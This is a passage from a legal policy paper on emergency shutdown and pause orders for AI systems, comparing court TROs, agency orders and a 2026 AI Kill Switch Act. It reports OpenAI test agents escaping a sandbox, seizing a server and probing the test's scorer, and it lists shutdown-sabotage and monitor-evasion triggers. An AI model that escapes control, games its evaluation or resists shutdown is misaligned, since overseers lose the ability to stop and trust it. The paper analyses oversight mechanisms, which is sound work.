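The full court heard three hours of argument on 29 September 2026, more than 18 months after the flights. Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026) reports that many judges seemed sceptical of the government but did not indicate when they would rule. A ruling for Boasberg would not restore the four months the passengers lost.

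An AI case could easily produce the same argument. Suppose a developer is sending R-17's weights to a partner's data centre when the judge telephones. A trillion weights take up four terabytes, which would take about 53 minutes to send at ten gigabits a second. In the 40 minutes between Boasberg's two orders, the developer could send three-quarters of the file. If the written order then said only "do not transfer the weights", the developer's lawyers could argue that the transfer had begun before the order existed. The judge should say what happens to a transfer in progress and to any weights that have already arrived, and have the developer's lawyer read her oral instructions back to her before the call ends.

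Some of Boasberg's difficulties arise only in suits against the government. Rao and Walker objected to a judge questioning officials about national security. A private developer could not raise that objection for itself, although the government might raise it for a developer running a model for the military. Civil contempt can also produce results sooner. In October 2026, a judge held three senior federal officials in civil contempt after immigration authorities rearrested a man whom a court order had freed and then repeatedly failed to tell the court (Boyle 2026, *Pa. Judge Holds Feds In Civil Contempt In Immigration Case*).

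### Enforcing the order against the funding freeze

Disobedience of a court order often looks more like delay than open refusal. On 31 January 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island issued a TRO that barred the Trump administration from freezing grants to a group of states. A week later, Neronha, James, Bonta and colleagues (2025) told him in *Plaintiff States' Motion for Enforcement of the Temporary Restraining Order* that billions of dollars were still missing. State officials who repeatedly checked the federal payment website found that some grant accounts had vanished and others were marked as suspended "for agency review".

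The government said that it had frozen some of the money under an earlier memorandum that the states had not challenged, and that payments were slow for "operational and administrative reasons". The states answered that the judge had forbidden a freeze "under any other name or title", and that agencies able to stop the money in less than 24 hours could not need more than a week to release it.

The applicants had to show that the government knew about the order, that the order was clear, that the government could comply and that it had not. They asked only for a further order to restore the money at once, not for a penalty. The judge granted it on 10 February, three days after they asked. For someone enforcing an emergency AI order, a request like this would usually be a better first step than contempt, because it is quick and lets the judge close a loophole before anybody argues about punishment.

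A developer could use either of the government's excuses, by renaming R-17 or by saying that a cluster takes days to shut down safely. The judge could check the second excuse by asking for the logs of the developer's last few interruptions, which would show how long stopping takes. The states could see on a website that the money had not arrived, but an outsider cannot see whether a training run has stopped unless the order gives her a way to find out.

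### Checking that the machines have stopped

The easiest check is a sworn certificate. Trademark law already lets a judge order a defendant to report under oath, within 30 days, how it has complied with an injunction. For a TRO, the deadline should be closer to 24 hours. An officer of the developer would state when R-17 ran its last training step, give the hash of the final checkpoint, and list every copy and who holds it. Lying would be a crime, but an honest officer can still overlook a copy, as OpenAI did in July.

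Electricity use is harder to fake. If each of the 100,000 chips draws 1.4 kilowatts while training, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the cluster uses 140 megawatts. The landlord's meters would show a steep drop if the chips fell idle, but a much smaller one if the developer moved them to other lawful work. An order limited to R-17 is fairer to the developer but harder to check, and the judge will need the records of the software that assigns jobs to the machines. Since the developer keeps those records, a neutral engineer should copy them on the first day.

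Isolation is easier to check from outside. Network equipment counts the data passing through it, so the count should stop rising once engineers cut a line, and the carrier at the other end can confirm this without trusting the developer. Every exception weakens this check. If the judge lets the cluster keep sending its security logs to an outside firm, somebody has to examine what travels over that connection. Traffic counts also can't detect an employee carrying data out on a drive.

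The judge could appoint an engineer to check for cheating. The engineer could visit without notice, confirm that the cables are still disconnected, seal them, and compare the machines' own records with the certificate and the meter readings. Two or three visits in 14 days would probably deter most cheating by a large company, because its staff would have to lie to a court officer in person to hide it.

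### Copies elsewhere and clusters abroad

An order against the developer covers its copies of R-17 wherever they are, but a cloud provider or research partner holding a copy is bound only once it knows about the order. In the funding case, the judge made the government's lawyers notify every defendant agency by 9 a.m. on the next working day and file a copy of the notice with him. A pause order could require similar notice within hours to everyone listed as holding a copy of R-17.

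An American judge can reach a cluster abroad if an American company runs it, because her order binds the company, which has offices, bank accounts and executives in the United States. A foreign landlord with no American business can ignore the order. Companies that operate in both countries are harder. In *Next Investments, LLC v. Bank of China* (2021), the Second Circuit refused to hold banks in contempt for failing to freeze a defendant's money, partly because it doubted that the orders reached accounts at foreign branches. That doubt rested partly on a New York rule about bank branches, which would not apply to a data centre, and partly on respect for foreign legal systems, which would still be relevant. The applicant had also never tried to enforce the orders against the banks before asking the court to punish them, so an AI applicant should serve the overseas provider on the first day.

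If a foreign operator will not cooperate, a judge can at least order American companies to stop carrying its traffic. In December 2013 Microsoft obtained an order in Texas allowing it to block communications between computers in the United States and 18 internet addresses in Europe that the ZeroAccess botnet was using, while European police acted against the servers themselves. Blocking traffic this way would protect American networks from an escaped agent, but it would not pause a training run, which can continue without any connection to the United States.

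### A system that resists

All of this assumes that the machines do what their operators tell them. Perez warns that a sufficiently capable AI system might work around an attempt to stop it. A judge cannot fine or jail software, so the order has to be addressed to people who control equipment that the system cannot reach. Those people should use records that the system cannot alter to confirm that it has stopped.

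## Orders issued by an agency first and reviewed by a court afterwards

Unlike a judge, who must wait for someone to bring a case, many American regulators can issue a summary agency order on their own initiative. The order binds as soon as the recipient gets it, and the recipient can contest it only afterwards, before the agency or a court. For AI, an official would telephone the developer, the engineers would stop the training run, and the developer could challenge the order the next day.

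Congress has not been consistent about which agencies may issue emergency orders before a court reviews them. A federal inspector who finds that a strip mine's waste dam is about to collapse onto a village must order the mine to stop at once. When a factory is about to explode, the inspector can warn everyone in it, but only a judge can order it to close.

### Who may stop what

The rule for factories is section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, reproduced in *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers* from OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency. The Secretary of Labor must ask a federal district court for the order, and a temporary restraining order issued without notice lasts at most five days instead of the usual 14. When Congress wrote the law, it considered letting the Secretary close workplaces without a judge and decided against it.

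Section 13 also contains a good precedent for saving checkpoints during a pause. A judge can order workers out of a building, but must exempt those needed to keep a continuous process able to restart or to shut it down safely. A pause order would need the same exception for the engineers who write the final checkpoint. If the Secretary arbitrarily refuses to go to court, a worker who might be injured can sue to make him go.

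In Britain, an inspector who believes that an activity risks serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 that stops it immediately. The company has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal, and the notice stays in force during the appeal unless the tribunal suspends it.

The Clean Air Act's emergency section originally allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) only to sue, according to the 1970 text in George Washington University's *Legislative History and a Recounting of § 303 Uses*. That was sometimes enough. In November 1971, with dirty air trapped over Birmingham, Alabama, a federal judge signed a TRO in the middle of the night that shut down 23 companies' plants. Since 1977, the head of the EPA has also been able to issue an order directly if a lawsuit would be too slow to protect the public. The current version, in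 the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, requires the EPA to first consult state and local authorities and try to confirm that its information is accurate. The order lasts up to 60 days, but if the EPA sues within that time, the order lasts another 14 days, or longer if the court allows.

A company can wait a long time under an agency's order before the government goes to court. In May 2021 the EPA ordered Limetree Bay, an oil refinery in the US Virgin Islands, to stop operating after it had sprayed oil droplets over nearby homes. The company had already halted production, so in practice the order prevented a restart. The government filed its lawsuit 59 days after the order. Limetree, which had been short of money before the order, filed for bankruptcy the same day.

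The strip-mining power comes from a 1977 act in Title 30 of the U.S. Code (*Mineral Lands and Mining*). The inspector must halt only the part of the mine that causes the danger, and must describe that part and the violation in writing. The order expires after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing at the mine or close enough for people to visit it. Anyone who reports a danger may accompany the inspector if the report leads to a federal inspection. In a data centre, this rule would let an engineer who reported that an AI agent had entered her company's systems accompany the official reading the logs, though the developer would reasonably object if she worked for a rival.

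A mine operator who wants to reopen sooner asks the Secretary of the Interior, whose own inspector closed the mine. Under *Title 30* of the U.S. Code, the Secretary must rule on temporary relief within five days, and the request does not lift the order. The operator must show that he will probably win and that reopening will not endanger the public. This reverses the burden of proof in Granny Goose.

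Bank regulators have a similar power over a bank whose conduct is likely to make it insolvent before ordinary proceedings can finish. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, lets the Attorney General approve an emergency wiretap before a judge does, but he has to tell a judge at the time and apply for approval within seven days.

| Power | Who orders | Trigger | When it binds | How long it lasts | How soon review comes |
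| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workplace imminent danger | A judge, at the Secretary of Labor's request | Danger of death or serious injury before ordinary enforcement could remove it | When the judge orders it and the employer has notice | Five days, if issued without notice | A judge decides beforehand, and hears the employer within the five days |
| Clean Air Act, section 303 | The head of the EPA | Imminent and substantial danger to health, welfare or the environment, when a lawsuit would be too slow | On issue | 60 days, then 14 more or longer if the EPA sues | Usually when the EPA sues, which can be as late as day 60 |
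| Surface mining | A federal inspector | Imminent danger to the public, or significant and imminent environmental harm | On issue | Until the operator fixes the problem, but only 30 days without a public hearing | Five days for temporary relief and 30 for a decision, both from the Secretary; then a court |
| Temporary bank order | The bank's federal regulator | Conduct likely to cause insolvency or drain the bank's assets | When the regulator serves it | Until ordinary proceedings end | The bank has ten days to ask a court to suspend it |
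| Aircraft grounding | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | An air-safety emergency that needs immediate action | On issue | No fixed limit | The recipient has 60 days to ask an appeals court |
| FISA emergency surveillance | The Attorney General | An emergency, plus facts that would justify an ordinary order | On approval | Seven days without a judge's order | The government must apply within seven days |

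### Why the hearing can come afterwards

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking anyone's property without due process of law, and a similar clause binds the states. Due process normally requires some kind of hearing first, but the Supreme Court has allowed exceptions for emergencies for more than a century.

In 1906 Chicago health officials decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a cold-storage warehouse were rotten and demanded that the company hand them over to be destroyed. The company answered that the poultry would stay in the same condition for three months, which left time for a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the city did not have to hold a hearing first. The owner could sue afterwards, and the officials would then have to convince a jury that the food had been unfit to eat.

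A pause order is much milder than destroying the poultry, since it leaves the model in storage until a hearing, which is roughly what the warehouse company wanted. An order to delete the model's weights would be closer to that destruction. But officials are now far better protected from lawsuits over their mistakes than they were in 1908, so a later lawsuit should not be a developer's main safeguard.

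*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) supplied the test that courts now use. George Eldridge, a disabled man in Virginia, lost his benefits after officials read his answers to a questionnaire and reports from his doctors. He argued that he should have had a hearing first. The justices weighed what he stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and the extent to which more procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of extra hearings. Eldridge lost, mainly because doctors' reports are usually reliable and he could get a full hearing later, with back payments if he won. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that in the meantime Eldridge's family had lost their house and furniture.

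Under the Mathews test, a short pause without a prior hearing would probably be lawful. The developer in the earlier example would lose $4.8 million a day, which is a large loss but not usually a ruinous one over a few days, and the government's interest in preventing a disaster is as strong as any. The argument is weakest on the risk of a mistake, because methods for examining a model are much less settled than the methods doctors use to examine a bad back. A prompt hearing would therefore add more in an AI case than it would have in Eldridge's.

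The closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Recl. Assn* (1981), which concerned the federal power to halt strip mining immediately. Congress created that power largely in response to the 1972 collapse of a coal-waste dam near Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, which killed 124 people and left 4,000 homeless.

Lower courts disagreed about whether inspectors could close a mine without first holding a hearing. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Ass'n v. Andrus* reports an early ruling in the Virginia case that stopping work this way for up to 30 days denied due process. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia v. Andrus* reports that another court disagreed, because the government did not take over the mine and had to hold a hearing within 30 days. The Virginia trial judge then found that one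 company had won its appeals of all three immediate orders issued against it, but had suffered significant losses in the meantime. He barred further immediate orders until Congress wrote more objective criteria. He also thought the Secretary should have to answer a request for relief within 24 hours, not five days.

The justices reversed him on both points. They thought the criteria were specific enough, since an inspector had to ask, among other things, whether a rational person would expose himself to the danger for as long as it took to fix. In their view, the three successful appeals showed that the review process worked, and nobody had shown that the five-day limit had hurt a particular company or that a shorter one was practical. In a footnote, they left open a different result if an agency's record revealed "a pattern of abuse and arbitrary action".

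An AI statute could adapt the rational-person question by asking whether a sensible company would keep its own systems connected to the cluster before the developer had fixed the fault. This question would suit a July-style attack better than a training run whose danger lies in what the model might later be able to do.

In *Hodel*, the justices relied on an older case, which held that a later hearing is enough "where only property rights are concerned". If a court accepted the developer's argument that training a model is a form of speech, the agency would instead have to meet the stricter standard from *Freedman*, the film-censorship case. A statute that put the burden of proof on the agency and guaranteed a prompt ruling from a judge would satisfy either standard.

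### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed minutes after take-off. A Lion Air 737 MAX had crashed off Indonesia the previous October, and the two accidents killed 346 people. On 13 March the FAA barred US airlines from flying the model and everyone else from flying it in US airspace, but let planes already in the air land.

The FAA did not know why the planes had crashed when it acted. Refined satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths, and wreckage from Ethiopia also suggested a similarity, so the FAA concluded that it should investigate a possible common cause. A judge applying *Winter* might not have granted an injunction on that evidence, but few people now think the FAA acted too soon.

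If anything, the FAA acted late. As Perez recounts, China grounded the model on 11 March and the European regulator on 12 March, so the FAA was the last of the main aviation regulators to act. On 12 March its acting head had said that its review gave no basis for a grounding. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report, FAA analysts had already estimated in December 2018, after the first crash, that the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The agency let the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software.

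The grounding order had no end date. The FAA lifted it after 20 months, on 18 November 2020, when it issued a directive listing the corrections that each aircraft needed "before further flight". Boeing had to change the software of a system that pushed the plane's nose down automatically, and pilots needed new training. The FAA did not wait for all the accident investigations to finish, and Ethiopia published its final report only in December 2022. The FAA had handled the Boeing 787 similarly, grounding it in January 2013 after two battery failures and allowing flights again about three months later, once airlines had modified the battery system.

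An AI order should copy the grounding's conditions for resuming service. Perez describes the grounding as the start of a process in which somebody has to identify the fault, fix it and prove that the fix works. An order isolating a cluster could state, at the outset or within a few days, what the developer has to show before the isolation ends.

Copying the grounding order's lack of an end date would be risky. Regulators have certified aircraft for decades and broadly agree on what makes a plane airworthy, so Boeing knew what it had to prove, even though proving it took 20 months. No similar standard exists for a safe AI model. If an agency could hold R-17 until the developer proved it safe, the order might never end. Leaving the chips idle for 616 days, as long as the grounding lasted, would cost nearly $3 billion. Boeing had itself recommended the grounding to the FAA, so the episode does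 not show how such an order would fare against a company that fought it.

### Judges and agencies compared

An agency's largest advantage is that it doesn't need a lawsuit. A statute lets it act without having suffered an injury or owning a trade secret. It can also send somebody to investigate, while a judge sees only what the parties bring her. The events of July 2026 suggest that this matters more than the hours an agency saves by signing its own order. If OpenAI had been required to report the seizure of its server within a day, an agency would have known about it by 6 July, the day before the company resumed its tests.

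Once an agency knows whom to call, hours matter, and an official could reach a developer's security staff much faster than a court could rule. But the difference between an hour and a day is trivial for a training run planned weeks ahead.

Agencies also have an advantage over courts if they have technical expertise. On 6 July a judge would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of its repairs, but an agency's engineers could have tried to break out of the rebuilt environment. Specialists can also find remedies short of a halt. Perez cites the 2023 recall of two million Teslas, which the company carried out through a software update while the cars stayed on the road.

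No American agency currently has both that kind of expertise about AI and the power to use it. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation works with developers under voluntary agreements. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under the state's frontier-AI law, but Perez points out that the law doesn't specify what the office should do with an urgent report or ensure that the office has the knowledge or authority to intervene. If legislators created a summary power now, they would be giving it to officials who had never examined a computing cluster.

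Expertise can also make an agency slower to act. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX, and grounding it meant accepting that the certification might have missed something. An AI agency that had tested a model and raised no objection would have to accept the same about its testing if the model later escaped. Its officials would also answer to a president who might want to help or punish a particular company. A federal judge has life tenure and no earlier decision about the model to defend, so she could more easily doubt both the agency and the developer.

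A judge has less freedom to doubt an agency's conclusions when the agency acts first and the court reviews its decision afterwards. Under the Starbucks decision, a judge owes no deference to the preliminary view of an agency that asks for an injunction. But when the Secretary of the Interior has already ruled on a mine closure, the reviewing court must accept any factual finding supported by substantial evidence. If AI legislation followed the mining act, the engineers' opinion about training run R-17 would carry more weight if the agency stopped the run before going to court. Officials would then have a reason to act first even when they had time to ask a judge.

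Agencies and courts both make mistakes, and the cost of a mistake depends largely on how long the order lasts. On the earlier example's figures, a mistaken five-day pause would cost $24 million in idle chips, and a mistaken order lasting the 60 days allowed by the Clean Air Act would cost $288 million. The FAA's hesitation in 2019 suggests that officials do not reliably err towards stopping things. Critics of regulators often argue that they do, because the public blames officials for disasters they allowed and seldom notices benefits they blocked.

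A British case shows how a review can correct an honest mistake. In 2013 inspectors found corroded metal on stairways and walkways leading to the helicopter deck of a Chevron oil platform in the North Sea, and served a prohibition notice. Chevron had the metal tested on shore, and the tests showed it was strong enough. The inspectors argued that the tribunal should judge the notice on what they could have known at the time. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court held instead that the tribunal could rely on the later tests. In an AI case, a judge should likewise be able to lift an order because testers have since shown that the official misread the logs, without having to find that the official was careless.

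### An order that dies unless a judge confirms it

The two models can be combined by letting an agency issue an order that binds at once but lapses within days unless a judge confirms it. FISA already works this way, as did the Clean Air Act between 1977 and 1990, when an EPA order lapsed after 24 hours unless the agency sued. If it did, the order lasted 48 hours or any longer period the court allowed.

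For AI, the procedure might run as follows:

- **At the start,** the official names the run or cluster in writing, gives the facts and the reason a judge could not act in time, and tells the judge on duty.
- **Within 48 hours,** the agency files a sworn application that would satisfy Rule 65.
- **By the end of the fifth day,** the judge hears both sides, with the burden on the agency. If she has not confirmed the order by then, it ends.
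- **After confirmation,** the order becomes an ordinary TRO, and the usual 14 days and preliminary-injunction hearing follow.

A five-day limit is a compromise. Congress began with 24 hours for emergency wiretaps too, then allowed 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. Since it lengthened both deadlines, one day is probably too short, particularly when an engineer has to explain a computing cluster to a judge unfamiliar with them. Five days is also the limit for a TRO without notice in workplace cases and for the Secretary's ruling on a closed mine. On the earlier testing timetable, examiners would have finished only about 600 attempts by then, so the judge would decide only whether the agency's facts were true and whether the danger remained. Testing could continue under the TRO.

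The most important drafting choice is whether an order stays in force if nobody rules on it. Under the mining act, a closed mine stays closed while the operator waits for an answer. The AI Kill Switch Act would similarly keep an order in force while the developer sought review. In the hybrid, the order would lapse if the judge did not rule in time, so an overworked judge could let a dangerous run restart by accident. It would be sensible to let the judge extend the order once, for 48 hours, with written reasons. The agency can plan for a known deadline, whereas a developer cannot plan for an order that lasts until somebody reads its objection.

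The agency should not be able to escape the deadline by issuing the same order again, as the Interior Department did with its offshore-drilling moratorium in 2010. Perez, who also wants AI emergency orders to expire quickly, would allow renewal on "a fresh showing of necessity". He would let the agency control the order and give the affected companies prompt review. Requiring a judge's approval for any renewal would be safer, because the officials who issued an order are less likely than a judge to notice that it was unnecessary.

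If the judge refuses to approve a wiretap, FISA also generally bars the government from using what it recorded, unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury and the Attorney General approves its use. An AI statute could require the agency to return the logs and test results it gathered under an order that the court rejects, with the same exception. Officials would then have less reason to use emergency orders to search a company's systems.

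FISA also protects telephone companies, landlords and others from lawsuits when they help with an emergency request. Perez wants emergency orders to reach the firms that supply computing power, host models or carry an agent's requests to its tools. These firms would comply sooner if a similar rule stopped the developer from suing them for doing so.

Judges might confirm whatever the agency sent them. The FISA court has approved nearly all the applications it has received, although the government revises or withdraws some weak ones before a ruling. But that court normally hears only the government, because the target must not find out about the wiretap. A developer under a pause order already knows about it, so its lawyers can attend the hearing and its engineers can contest the facts.

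The hybrid would not help if the agency did nothing, which may be the more likely failure. The workplace law lets an endangered employee sue to make the Secretary go to court, but such a suit would usually take too long in an AI emergency. Victims and state attorneys general should therefore keep the right to apply directly to a judge.

The Clean Air Act lets the EPA issue its own order only when a lawsuit would not protect people in time, and an AI statute should set the same condition. The agency could then isolate a cluster while an AI system was escaping from it and explain itself afterwards. It could rarely act first against a training run that the developer had announced for next month, because it would have time to ask a judge.

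## AI shutdown orders issued or proposed in 2026

American officials have already used an order-first power against an AI company. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, and Anthropic withdrew both for all users. That year, legislators in Washington and London also proposed laws that would let a cabinet secretary or minister directly order an AI shutdown.

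### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic had released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers under a programme run with the government. Claude Fable 5, released to the public on 9 June, had classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. On 12 June the department suspended access to both versions for every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic.

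Perez reconstructs the episode from Anthropic's statements and press reports. The department called its order an export-control directive and cited national-security authorities, but the government has published neither the text nor the legal basis. American export rules generally treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which may be why the directive covered Anthropic's staff. An executive order on AI the president had signed a week earlier did not provide a legal basis, because it expressly declines to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

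Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios report that Perez cites.

The government's reason was that someone had demonstrated a way around the safeguards. It disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

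The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos by 26 June. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass, regained full access on 30 June and redeployed Fable worldwide on 1 July.

That month, the government also asked OpenAI to delay the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied under protest. The government issued no order and relied on voluntary agreements, so OpenAI had nothing to challenge in court.

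### The directive compared with a restraining order

To get a TRO, the Commerce Department would have needed an affidavit, which it could probably have obtained from whoever demonstrated the bypass. That person could have sworn to what they typed and what Fable produced. Proving irreparable harm would have been harder. If other public models could do the same things, an attacker could switch to one of them, and withdrawing Fable would prevent very little. In the version of Posner's formula used earlier, q, the amount by which the order reduces the chance of disaster, would be small. The government may have had classified evidence to rebut this point, but no judge weighed it before the order took effect.

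A judge would also have had to describe the injury in writing and explain why it was irreparable. Anthropic presumably knows what the directive said, but other developers do not, so they cannot tell what kind of bypass would get their own models withdrawn.

The directive formally let Americans keep using the models, but in practice it was a ban, as Anthropic could have told the department beforehand. The justices in Carroll had warned about this risk of issuing orders without hearing from the other side. The directive also went further than its stated reason justified. The bypass defeated the safeguards on Fable, but Mythos's users already had a version with some safeguards lifted, so the bypass was a weak reason to cut them off. Barring foreign employees may also have kept out some of the engineers who could have fixed the problem.

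The government announced no end date, and Fable returned 19 days after the order. A TRO signed on 12 June would have expired on 26 June unless the judge extended it. A federal judge could have allowed up to 28 days, so the length was not extreme, but she would have had to put her reasons for the extra five days in the record.

As far as the public record shows, Anthropic did not get a hearing before a neutral person. If the directive relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a lawsuit would have been difficult, because the act exempts the department's decisions from most of the ordinary rules on court review of agencies. A company can mainly argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. Anthropic had sued the Department of War in March over a different dispute, but this time it complied and made its case in public.

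The directive took effect faster than any court could have acted, and it ended once Anthropic had fixed a specific fault. A careful judge might have reached much the same result. But the officials did not have to state in advance what would satisfy them, and another company might have got worse terms. The directive also concerned only who could use the models, so it is not a precedent for pausing a training run.

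### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on 23 July. Under the text on Lieu's website, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would make rules requiring the largest developers to be able to stop their systems. The Secretary could also order them to stop those systems in an emergency. The company would carry out the order itself, since the bill gives the department no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

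The emergency power depends on a "covered incident", which has to happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Any of these would count:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
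- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

The Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred", after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. This is a strict condition for an emergency power. A mine inspector can act when a dam is about to fail, and a judge can act on a threat, but the Secretary would have to wait for an incident. The condition does protect developers from orders based only on an official's worry, and it largely avoids the need to estimate the odds of a disaster.

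The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It may require the company to stop inference (running a trained model to produce answers), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. The company must then preserve the model's weights and telemetry (operating records) as soon as practicable, notify users of the order where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The department must verify compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic means. These provisions improve on Rule 65, which leaves judges to devise their own checks.

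The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order. If the department had used this procedure on 12 June, Anthropic would have had until 14 June to ask for reconsideration and until 11 August to go to court, and an unanswered request would have counted as refused by 19 June.

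The bill sets no deadline for the D.C. Circuit to rule. The company could ask the court to suspend the order meanwhile, but under the usual test it would have to show that it was likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm. Under Granny Goose, by contrast, the burden falls on whoever wants the restraint to continue. Appeals courts do not normally hear witnesses, so a company that thought the department had misread its logs could not question the official who read them. The Secretary must send Congress a report on the determination and the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require the Secretary to give the company written reasons.

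The order lacks three things that a TRO has, or that an AI version would need. It has no expiry date, no judge approves it beforehand or within a fixed number of days, and none of the listed actions is expressly about training. The words "may include" suggest that the list isn't complete, so the Secretary could argue that pausing a training run was proportionate. Stopping inference would also halt reinforcement learning, which relies on the model's own attempts at tasks, but it would not clearly stop the earlier stage in which a model learns from existing text. The bill also covers only systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million. The hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips would take almost 21 days to use that much, so a model training on it would not be covered until then.

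Congress could easily add the expiry date. The bill already allows a week for reconsideration, including the company's 48 hours. Congress could give a federal judge the same week to confirm the order under the hybrid procedure, and the order would lapse if the judge did not confirm it.

### The fines

A company that violated the emergency provisions could be fined up to $20 million a day, and other violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day. The higher fine is about four times the $4.8 million a day that a paused cluster costs in the earlier example, so it ought to be enough to make a developer stop training. It might not make a developer withdraw a popular model, because a product that earned much more than $20 million a day could be worth keeping online for a few days, although the company would also have to consider its reputation and later lawsuits.

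The department must give a company notice and the opportunity for a hearing before fining it, but the company would have to shut down its product without a prior hearing. *SEC v. Jarkesy*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision on securities fraud, may also entitle the company to a jury trial before a fine, which would delay the fine further.

The quicker way to enforce an order would be for the Attorney General to ask a federal judge for "appropriate relief", as the bill allows. Because of the Starbucks decision, though, the government would probably still have to pass the Winter test. A clause making the Secretary's order enforceable unless the company showed a serious error would remove the need for that test.

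The bill also excuses technical defects that cause a violation if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovery. This exception is reasonable for a late report, but its literal wording would also excuse a developer whose shutdown mechanism failed on the day the Secretary ordered a shutdown.

### Whether the bill reaches the incidents behind it

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to both of that summer's incidents. It claims that OpenAI's model "went rogue" and that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. The bill probably would not have covered either incident.

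The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so the exclusion for structured testing was probably not written with the attack in mind. OpenAI's agents broke out during a cybersecurity test, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover an incident that began that way.

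The best argument that it would is that the attack took place outside the test. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, and nobody was controlling the agents once they were on Hugging Face's servers. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which presumably need not take place in a controlled environment. OpenAI's lawyers could make a decent case that the exclusion applies because the agents were still working on the test when they attacked Hugging Face.

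They could also dispute that the agents had a goal of their own. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". METR and Redwood Research found that the agents mainly aimed to understand how the test's scorer worked, which OpenAI had not asked them to do. The Secretary could cite that finding in reply, but an emergency order shouldn't have to depend on that kind of argument.

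The bill also leaves unclear whether its coverage test applies to a single model or to all of a company's AI systems. A company is covered only if it makes the technology available to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Lieu's office names GPT-5.6 Sol as the model that attacked Hugging Face, but Broadband Breakfast, citing Roll Call, reports that OpenAI had not released the model in the test. If "such technology" means a particular model, no model would be covered in the calendar year of its release, because it would have had no revenue the year before. Fable 5, for example, was three days old when Anthropic withdrew it. The sponsors surely meant all of a company's AI systems, but they should fix the wording, even though the Secretary could update the definitions by rule.

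The bypass that led to the June directive fits the bill's definition of a loss of control even less well, because a model that helps a person who has tricked it is pursuing that person's goal, not its own. The Secretary might argue that the model disobeyed its developer in a "high-stakes context", which the bill also lists as a loss of control. But if researchers demonstrated the bypass during a test, the exclusion would apply again, and nobody had shown $100 million in damage.

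An exclusion is justified because developers need to run tests in which a model tries to disable its own off switch, and they would run fewer if every successful attempt triggered a report and a possible shutdown. But the exclusion should apply only while the effects stay inside the test environment. With that change, OpenAI would have had to report that the agents had seized its internal server, although the bill's 15-day deadline would have fallen after the attack.

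### Supporters and critics

The sponsors argue that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that nothing now requires developers to be able to stop their own systems. Their press release cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement. The poll is evidence that voters want an off switch, but not that they want the Secretary to decide when to use it. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that developers who can shut down their agents will be able to use them in riskier markets, because "brakes are the reason cars go fast". Congress set a precedent in 1893 when, as Perez notes, it required interstate trains to have continuous brakes. But that law gave control of the brakes to the train's engineer, whereas H.R. 9917 would let the Secretary, as well as the developer, decide when to shut a system down.

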